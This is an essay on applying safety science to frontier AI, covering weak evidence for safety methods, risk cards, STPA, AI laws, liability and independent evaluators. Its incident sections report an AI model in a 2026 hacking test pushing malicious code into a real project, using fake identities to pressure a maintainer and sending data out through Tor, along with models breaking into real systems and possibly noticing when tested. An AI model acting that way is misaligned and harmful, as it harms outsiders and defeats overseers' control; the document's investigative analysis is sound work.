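Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. The interviewees said that a company may update the model halfway through a trial, participants get better at using AI, and people in the comparison group may use it too. A drug company can keep an experimental drug from its comparison group, but participants in an AI trial can open a chatbot at home.

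People may also refuse to join the comparison group. In a separate trial of whether AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) found that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial would underestimate its benefits. METR considers the data unreliable.

These are good reasons to doubt a trial that tries to measure what the latest model can do, but weaker reasons to avoid studying people altogether, because people change more slowly than models. For example, people tend to rely too much on convincing explanations, and findings about this from 2020 could still apply to a model released this month, though researchers would need to check.

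Researchers also disagree about what such studies should measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the studies should describe how AI changes the way people work, instead of testing for a single yes-or-no effect. Hong's step-by-step records show why such a description is useful. But a company deciding how much protection a model needs also has to know how large the effect is, and it can't learn that from a description of a few volunteers.

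### Human-washing

Some people who are sceptical about human research want more of it. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that existing trials of people working with AI were "really methodologically poorly designed". Others said some studies did not answer their own research questions, or measured ideas such as trust badly.

Bo and colleagues therefore warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants superficially to make their work look valid. They fear this will happen if conferences start to expect human studies before researchers have learned to do them well, which would be another case of adopting a practice in name only. Reviewers would have trouble spotting it, because AI evaluation has "virtually no established standards of best practice", according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which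 proposes standards for trials.

Among the 128 explainable AI papers that tested explanations on people, Suh and colleagues found that 13 did not report how many took part. Many of the 128 studies used students, although the tools were meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes. A pilot could favour the explanation in either test and still follow the AI's advice when it was wrong.

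## The argument that the safety sciences are themselves at fault

Some safety scientists think their own field has given people good reason to ignore it. In their view, engineers, managers and doctors often resist because safety scientists offer methods that are unproven, take too long to use, or mostly produce paperwork. If AI researchers run many poor studies of people, their colleagues will likewise have good reason to ignore such studies.

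### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate two things that people usually lump together. Safety work is what an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits, forms and meetings. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help to prevent injuries, but a company also uses it as evidence for customers and regulators, who might not let it operate otherwise, because it can hardly measure how safe its work is.

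Safety work can grow a great deal for this reason alone. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, told Australian workplace inspectors about a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. They had also seen supervisors who used to spend all their time with their crews start spending half the day on the next day's paperwork. Supervision matters for safety, so the paperwork may make the work more dangerous in such cases.

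They also pointed out that safety work acts indirectly. A guard on a saw works once someone has fitted it, but a written risk assessment works only if the worker notices a hazard, changes the plan because of it and carries out the change, and the change then reduces the danger. If each step happened 70% of the time, independently of the others, the assessment would help in only 24% of cases (0.7⁴).

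### A trial of risk assessment cards

Many companies ask workers to fill in a short risk assessment card, often called a "Take 5", before they start a task. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) reports a trial on a construction project with about 80 workers, who normally handed in around 100 cards a month. For two weeks, managers required three cards per worker per day, and the total rose to 101 a day. The managers then made the cards optional, banned them, and made them optional again.

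Safety work had grown about twentyfold with no visible change in how safely people worked. A researcher who watched how carefully they worked, for example whether they checked their tools and looked out for colleagues, found no difference between the phases. Workers sometimes changed their plans after seeing the site, but never during or straight after filling in a card. Many filled in their cards before they arrived, and one had a whole booklet ready.

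Most workers still thought the cards were useful for somebody else. Experienced workers recommended them for novices, and people doing ordinary jobs recommended them for dangerous jobs, but those doing the dangerous jobs did not find them helpful either. During the ban, one crew with a risky and unfamiliar job filled in cards anyway to "cover their ass".

The trial covered one site for about six months, and the observer knew which phase was under way. It included too few novices to show whether novices learn anything from the cards. Rae, one of the researchers, already doubted the value of such paperwork. But the trial compared the same workers with and without the cards, which few studies of safety work have done.

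### What safety professionals do all day

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied safety professionals in their own organisations. The professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and dealing with colleagues. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and they did not draw on safety science. There was little earlier research to compare this with. Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional*, note that a review of more than 100 publications had found hardly any empirical studies of the job.

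The same study also supports the older explanation based on power. The professionals found it hard to get physical changes made, and line managers' aims took priority over their advice. Safety professionals who lack the power to make physical changes may well end up running meetings about the problems instead.

### Theories that researchers seldom test

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, the safety researchers Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) call for reform. They complain that researchers produce many papers on every safety theory but few good tests of whether acting on it helps. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought a line of research makes progress only if new theories predict things nobody else expected and some of those predictions come true.

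Safety cases do badly by this standard. The journal *Safety Science* first mentioned them in 1996, when they were already widespread in industry. Twenty years later, a review written partly by the original researchers still called for research on whether they work. STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, has hardly changed since 2004. Nobody has found a case in which STAMP and a rival model, Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), make different predictions that could be tested against each other.

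Rae and colleagues also describe how a method can gain a reputation without being tested. Its inventor shows, in hindsight, that it could have prevented a famous accident. Companies then try it without comparing it to anything and call it a success. Reviewers cite its popularity as evidence, and researchers treat practitioners who don't adopt it "like misbehaving children".

The reformers make seven commitments, chiefly to watch people do real work before prescribing changes, to study how practitioners use a method instead of demonstrating it themselves, and to treat practitioners as partners. They would also study ordinary work rather than accidents, because accidents are rare and researchers usually know them only through other people's reports. This last commitment may go too far. Cooper's interviews about mishaps in anaesthesia revealed patterns that an observer might have needed years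 of watching routine operations to see.

### Why accident investigators ignore systemic models

STAMP and FRAM are systemic models, which explain an accident by interactions across a whole system rather than by a chain of causes. For *Systemic accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries about why practitioners seldom use such models. Most of the practitioners had not heard of the best-known ones. The table shows some of the obstacles the experts raised.

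| Obstacle | All 42 | Group that raised it most |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis has to show who was accountable | 45% | Researchers, 67% |
| The models are not designed for practitioners | 43% | Human factors specialists, 80% |
| A method needs evidence that it works | 38% | Human factors specialists, 60% |
| The research is too conceptual | 26% | Accident investigators, 56% |
| The analysis takes too much time | 26% | Accident investigators, 44% |
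| Company policy affects the analysis | 26% | Human factors specialists, 50% |

The groups were small and the sample was not representative, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The sample included just nine full-time accident investigators, and only one of them raised the need for evidence. One health and safety professional said that validity came "very much down the line", after speed and whether colleagues understood the technique.

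Safety scientists can fairly be blamed for making models that are hard to use and for publishing them mainly in journals that most practitioners don't read. They are less to blame for the most common obstacle, which is that some people who analyse accidents don't want a model that spreads responsibility upwards, and clearer manuals would not change that. One specialist described analyses done mainly to find out whether a prosecution would succeed. An investigator said that managers who investigate their own accidents will not examine their own management chain.

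Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, consulted another 29 safety experts and also found a gap between the methods researchers favour and those practitioners use.

### Whether two analysts would agree

A company that pays for an analysis will want to know whether a different analyst would have reached the same result. Underwood and Waterson's interviewees thought that an analyst's background affects the findings. Full-time investigators address this by having colleagues challenge their conclusions, but several interviewees expected agreement to be harder to reach with systemic models, which are qualitative. One said that anyone would get "laughed out of the room" for using an AcciMap, a diagram of causes at different levels of a system, to argue that the system was safe.

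These are opinions and do not measure how often analysts disagree. The construction trial gives more direct evidence, because people at the same firm disagreed about whether certain tools were a fire hazard and how close a person on fire watch had to stand. Two workers could therefore describe the same job differently on their cards without either being careless.

Small disagreements can also grow when a method turns judgements into numbers. In FMEA, for example, analysts multiply their scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If one analyst scores a failure 8, 3 and 5, the product is 120. A colleague whose scores are each one point lower gets 56, and one whose scores are each one point higher gets 216, so the same failure could end up near the bottom or the top of the list.

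Disagreement between analysts matters less when the goal is to improve a design. If two teams find different hazards, and all the hazards are real, the designers can fix them all. But a regulator comparing two products, or a company setting a pass mark, needs analysts who agree.

### Forty-seven methods for health software

Outsiders also have to decide which method to use. For *Human factors methods for designing safe health information technology*, Awad, Begg and colleagues (2026) asked 21 human factors experts which methods they would use to design software such as electronic prescribing systems, and the experts named 47. They chose among them partly by value, time and money, and adapted them to each project, with one expert never having used any of them in its "purist form".

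Leaving out steps is sensible for an expert, who knows which ones a project can do without. A hospital's software team does not know this. Some of the experts wanted to teach clinicians and designers to use the methods themselves, but Russ and colleagues had doubted that anyone could learn enough in a brief workshop.

In Awad and colleagues' study, the seven experts who worked outside health care named more methods for predicting human error than the 14 who worked in it, and only the outside group mentioned measuring workload. Useful methods may therefore be going unused in hospital software. But the difference could also arise because most of the health experts were academics, while most of the others were practitioners. Awad and colleagues want researchers to show that the methods are feasible and effective on real health software projects.

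### Remedies that can make things worse

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, make a more radical criticism. They extend Bainbridge's argument about automation to training, procedures and design, claiming that all of these can worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Designers and managers plan for work as they imagine it, but real work always differs, and people adapt to make up the difference. Treating all variation as error when designing a remedy can remove the flexibility that kept the system running.

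Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure on new monitoring equipment, staff had to label channels, reset sensors and arrange the display before every operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that people in unusual situations can be safer when they depart from a procedure than when they follow it.

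Their examples show that remedies can backfire, but not how often. Some of the examples would also trouble a traditional human factors specialist. Few specialists of any school would defend Boeing for not telling 737 MAX pilots about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The heart surgery example is an argument for doing design well, because better observation of the team might have led to a better display.

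### Disagreements that confuse outsiders

Hollnagel and Dekker are critics of the traditional approach to safety, which is to identify hazards, control them and check that people comply. In a long dispute, critics have called this approach Safety I. The alternative, Safety II, is to study how people usually get the job done and help them adapt.

Suppose nurses often skip a step when they set up an infusion pump. One specialist might redesign the pump so that they cannot skip it. Another might retrain the nurses and audit them against a standard procedure. A third would ask why skipping the step makes sense on a busy ward, and might change the procedure. A hospital manager who consulted all three could reasonably be unsure whose advice to follow.

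The published advice conflicts in the same way. Wears and Hunte (2014), in *Seeing patient safety 'Like a State'*, compare the orthodox approach to patient safety, which favours standardisation, to authoritarian state planning. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, credits formal, legally required safety management with "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail. Those industries also changed their equipment, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from safety management. Even OHS Body of Knowledge's *Global Concept* (2019), a reference text for Australian safety professionals, states that nobody has clearly set out the theories that make up the "science of safety".

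The sides agree more than their labels suggest. Provan describes the traditional approach as incomplete, not wrong. He would still insist on a harness for anyone working five metres up and supports for a three-metre trench. The dispute is mostly about the procedures and documents that companies add to such controls. It will probably continue until the competing theories make different predictions that researchers can test.

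### What safety scientists can say in reply

One reply is that researchers can study real work only if organisations give them access. The trial of the cards, for example, was possible because a group of companies and government bodies agreed to ban some of their own safety paperwork for a while. Rae and colleagues call this an excuse. Organisations try out new safety practices all the time and need nobody's permission to record what happens. They are wary of researchers partly because earlier projects brought them expensive new tools instead of useful information.

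Limited access restricts what researchers can test, but it hardly excuses twenty years without evaluating safety cases, which companies were already writing. Researchers can also sometimes evaluate a practice without waiting for accidents. They can check whether a form changes anyone's plan, as the construction study did, and if it never does, they have reason to doubt that the form improves safety.

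Another reply is that the criticism applies mainly to weak fixes and to methods of analysis. The evidence is much better for some strong fixes, such as Weitz's distinctive knobs and the interlocks that the Therac-25's manufacturer left out. People can also see why an interlock works, so they need less statistical evidence to trust it.

### How much the criticism explains

If weak evidence were the main reason for slow adoption, fields would adopt the best-supported remedies first. They often do the opposite.

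| Remedy | Evidence | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that differ in shape | An experiment and wartime experience | Standard in aircraft after the war, but nuclear plants still had rows of identical controls in the 1970s |
| Cameras that watch the driver | Clearly better than steering wheel sensors at detecting distraction | Tesla relied on the steering wheel for years |
| Pre-task risk cards | No sign of benefit in a field trial | Common in many industries, under more than thirty names |
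| More training after an accident | Little reason to expect it to fix a faulty design | The most common proposal at one New York hospital |
| STPA | Reports of flaws found, but no fair comparison with other methods | Still rare at AI developers |

Cost and authority explain the first four rows better than evidence does. Cards and training courses require no redesign, and a manager can show them to an inspector. The quality of the science therefore explains little of why strong fixes have been neglected for so long.

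The argument that the safety sciences are at fault applies better to hazard analysis in software and AI, where practitioners have asked for evidence that STPA works and nobody could show them a fair comparison. Surgeons who doubted the surgical safety checklist could also point to its mixed results. Poor teaching can lose an audience too, as Google's first STPA classes suggest.

Safety scientists are partly to blame when organisations adopt their methods in name only. They published methods that organisations could easily reduce to filling in a form, and they seldom checked how the methods were used. But the companies and regulators that accepted a completed form as proof of safety gave everyone a reason to do nothing more.

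## Ways to bring safety disciplines into AI development

Frontier AI developers already publish long documents about safety, so requiring more paperwork would probably change little. Five approaches have a track record in other industries: giving specialists a say over release, legal duties, liability, independent investigation, and teaching that uses familiar examples. By December 2026, AI companies and governments had begun to try versions of all five.

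### Specialists with a say over release

A company building an agent that edits its customers' code could add a system safety engineer to the team while it is still deciding what the agent may read, change and send. She would lead the hazard analysis and record who is responsible for each hazard. The company would need her signature to release the product, and a chief executive who overruled her would have to explain why to the board.

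This goes well beyond what developers have announced. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a smaller step, a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic lets a new model work widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks were hard to test in so short a time. A specialist who had worked with the team for months would at least know where to look for problems.

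Anthropic has also brought in outsiders. In October 2026 it gave desks, company equipment and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's terms have varied between projects.

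| Work by METR | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Review of risks from automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other data | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had |
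| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | It has no veto and can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data |

The first row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the last from Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

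METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, it wrote that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

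These reviews were not a check on release. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 weeks after the model went on the market, and counted those uneventful weeks as a reason for confidence.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the terms came out that METR had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. METR's right to publish partly addresses this criticism, because ignoring a public warning would embarrass Anthropic. But METR relies on a contract and lacks the legal authority of the bank examiners with whom Anthropic compares the arrangement.

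METR specialises in evaluating models, which takes different training from hazard analysis or human factors. So Anthropic could have excellent evaluators on site but nobody whose job is to ask how a tired engineer working at night might misread an agent's report.

The earlier cases support involving specialists from the start, as Boeing did with its flight decks. They provide much less evidence about an in-house veto, because the people who could block a medical device or a reactor control room worked for the regulator. An in-house veto could easily become a routine sign-off, especially if the specialist reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Perrow's advice to keep specialists in groups of about seven might help, since one person is easier to pressure into agreeing.

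### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

Three laws now impose safety duties on frontier AI developers, although New York's does not apply until January 2027.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
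| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Much like California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

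The attorneys general of the two states enforce the American laws, and the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, which would affect it far more than a fine of $1 million. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to what safety engineers would ask for. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must say who is responsible for managing each systemic risk, who monitors it and who checks that the controls work, and they must normally bring in independent evaluators. But neither the code nor the three laws require a company to employ a qualified safety engineer.

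None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and have it withdrawn from the European market, so its powers are more like those of the American car safety agency, which can order recalls, than those of the FDA. The FDA's review gave device makers a reason to hire specialists. SB 53 looks more like hospitals' duty to investigate their own accidents, because a company writes its own framework and assesses itself against it.

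Voluntary arrangements are weaker still. Anthropic says it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent evaluators. Yet in September 2026 it kept its latest model out of the British government's pre-release testing (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The company may have had good reasons, since an earlier British test had gone badly wrong, but no developer could withhold a product from required FDA review and still sell it.

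### Whether rules can keep up with models

People often object that any rule about AI will be out of date by the time it takes effect. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI were written before general-purpose models arrived, for systems with one narrow purpose. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Such thresholds become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

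A law can require a company to analyse hazards and report incidents without naming a technique, benchmark or type of model. It could require the company to search systematically for ways its product might cause harm, record who accepted each remaining risk, and show the analysis to someone competent to reject it. Regulators could put the technical details in guidance that they update every few months.

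A duty this general also lets companies do very little. Makers of electronic health records had to describe how they designed their software around its users, but many were certified without providing that description. Such a duty therefore works only if the reviewer has enough skilled staff to recognise a poor analysis and the power to send it back.

Reviewers cannot spend three months on each model if a new one arrives every few weeks. However, many hazards depend on what the product can access and who supervises it, and these change less often than the model inside it. A company could analyse the whole product once and then examine only what each new model changes. No earlier case shows whether this would work at the pace of AI development.

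### Liability and insurance

Liability could make a developer pay for hazards that would otherwise hurt only other people. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can find a company careless even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932, for example, a court blamed a tugboat owner for not having a working radio receiver on board. Few tugboats had one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

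The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned the reasoning into a formula. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs *B* when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *L* is the size of the loss and *P* is its probability. Suppose that a hazard analysis costs $500,000 and would lower the chance of a $200 million loss by one percentage point. It would save an expected $2 million, so a company that skipped it would have trouble defending itself. By this reasoning, voluntary standards already have some legal force, and a developer that adopts hazard analysis makes it harder for its competitors to call the method unreasonable.

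The formula is much harder to apply to the worst risks from AI. Nobody has a reliable value for *P*, and *L* could be more than the developer is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Courts are also slow. A Florida jury found against Tesla in 2025 over a 2019 crash, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in six years.

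The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. But its revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. Under these rules, someone injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove that its maker was careless.

Insurers could offer cheaper cover in return for safety measures, as one in Massachusetts did with anaesthetists. That insurer had several claims a year for the same kind of injury, so it could see whether monitoring helped. Insurers have no similar record of claims for catastrophic AI accidents, and some would rather not cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

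Kierans and colleagues propose capping the liability of AI developers whose safety practices a federal body has certified. They borrow the idea from nuclear power, where American law caps what an operator has to pay after an accident, and they acknowledge that the nuclear cap does not limit the damage. The anaesthetists' experience supports discounts for specific measures against a common injury, but a cap in return for certified documentation is so far only an idea. Such a cap could also reward paperwork, because a certifier can check a document far more easily than it can check whether the engineers used it.

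### How the July 2026 incident was investigated

Airlines and their regulators learn from nonfatal failures as well as from crashes. The fullest example in AI so far came in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

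On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within an hour, and staff then reviewed all 122 runs. A week later the institute's *Incident Report* disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The report found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute also told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people affected.

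The report openly described the institute's own part. Staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, they had set up the task wrongly, so it appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution. They had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. The institute's team replayed the incident in simulation and changed what the model knew at important moments. They then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*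 (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside the test.

The two organisations shared findings as they worked. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often detected that they were being tested. Readers would probably not know about this disagreement if only one report had come out.

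One investigator had run the test and the other had trained the model, so neither was independent in the way the NTSB is. The institute has therefore given METR the transcripts for a third review.

Both October reports concentrate on why the model misbehaved. A human factors specialist would also ask why capable people gave it internet access. Part of the reason, according to the August report, is that the institute had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. If investigations don't ask this question, "misalignment" could become the "pilot error" of AI, an explanation that is accurate but doesn't address the design of the test. The institute has avoided this so far. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

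### Outside investigators and confidential reports

Anthropic's handling of other incidents shows why outsiders are useful even before they start work. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting files for METR, it discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including one that revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

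The company also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. A company under pressure to disclose quickly will sometimes get the cause wrong, so it needs to publish a second report after taking more time to investigate.

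METR's agreement on these incidents lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR had earlier spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Investigators of AI incidents therefore need records that the agents cannot alter, much as air crash investigators need a flight recorder that survives the crash.

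Independent investigators of air and road accidents found design causes that the companies had played down, which supports the case for having such investigators in AI. But Tesla was able to leave the NTSB's recommendations unanswered for years, which shows the limits of this approach. A permanent AI investigator with a legal right to evidence is still a proposal. METR has access because companies invite it, and a company could invite a less demanding investigator next time.

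The new laws will produce few reports of near misses. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, plus some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. In the July incident nobody was hurt and the model deceived outsiders, so a company would probably not have to report a similar incident. The European definition of a serious incident also depends on harm.

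Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and removed their names. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about serious danger, which protects an engineer who accuses the company. Engineers who report their own mistakes, such as leaving the internet connected, need a different kind of protection, and the airlines' experience suggests that many more people would use it. A scheme offering this protection would decay if companies counted the reports but changed nothing in response.

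### Teaching with examples from AI

Engineers at Google took more interest in STPA once their instructors used Google's own systems as examples. AI developers could likewise use their own incidents as teaching examples. The table illustrates how the July test might look in a first lesson.

| Term in STPA | In the July test |
|---|---|
| Loss | Harm to a person or organisation outside the test |
| Hazard | An agent with hacking skills and no safeguards can reach outside systems |
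| Controller | The team running the test |
| Control actions | Allowing internet access and stopping a run |
| Feedback | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm on 28 July about behaviour that had begun on 25 July |
| Unsafe control action | The team does not stop a run when the agent starts contacting strangers |

The diagram would lead engineers to restrict the network to the tools the agent needs and to add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Both are strong fixes, but the institute chose them without using STPA, and everyone now knows how the incident ended. The example could be used to teach the method, but it isn't evidence that STPA would have found the hazard beforehand.

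Some safety methods have already been adapted for AI. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a November 2024 template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and a May 2025 example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. In October 2026, the institute set out which technical practices it thinks developers need most urgently.

Templates are the easiest part of a discipline to copy, so this route can deteriorate faster than the others, as the blameless postmortem did at many software companies. Familiar examples get engineers interested, but someone still has to work with them on their first real analysis.

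### Safety engineering at organisations that use AI

A developer cannot see most of the places where people will use its model, just as the maker of an infusion pump may not know where a hospital will use it. An AI agent might be harmless as a drafting tool but dangerous once a bank lets it move money. Someone at the bank has to decide what the agent may do, watch how staff use it and notice when an update changes its behaviour.

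Other industries already divide the work this way. Airlines have their own safety departments although they do not build aircraft. In 2011 American regulators told banks that they were responsible for the risks of the mathematical models they used, including those they bought. The regulators also said that people independent of a model's builders should challenge it. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, to monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these uses to December 2027 at the latest.

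One objection is that specialists are scarce and can do more good at a handful of developers than at thousands of customers. This is right for some hazards, because a hospital cannot inspect a model's training or correct a tendency to deceive. But the hospital can still limit which records the model can change. Customers also need different amounts of analysis, and a small clinic with a note-taking program needs far less than a bank with hundreds of agents.

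A bigger danger is that developers will use their customers' duties as an excuse. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to watch the road, but the car didn't prevent them from looking away. A contract requiring a hospital to check every answer would protect patients no better if the staff had no time to do it. Developers therefore have to tell customers which hazards they found and which checks they are relying on customers to do, and then find out whether people can do those checks.
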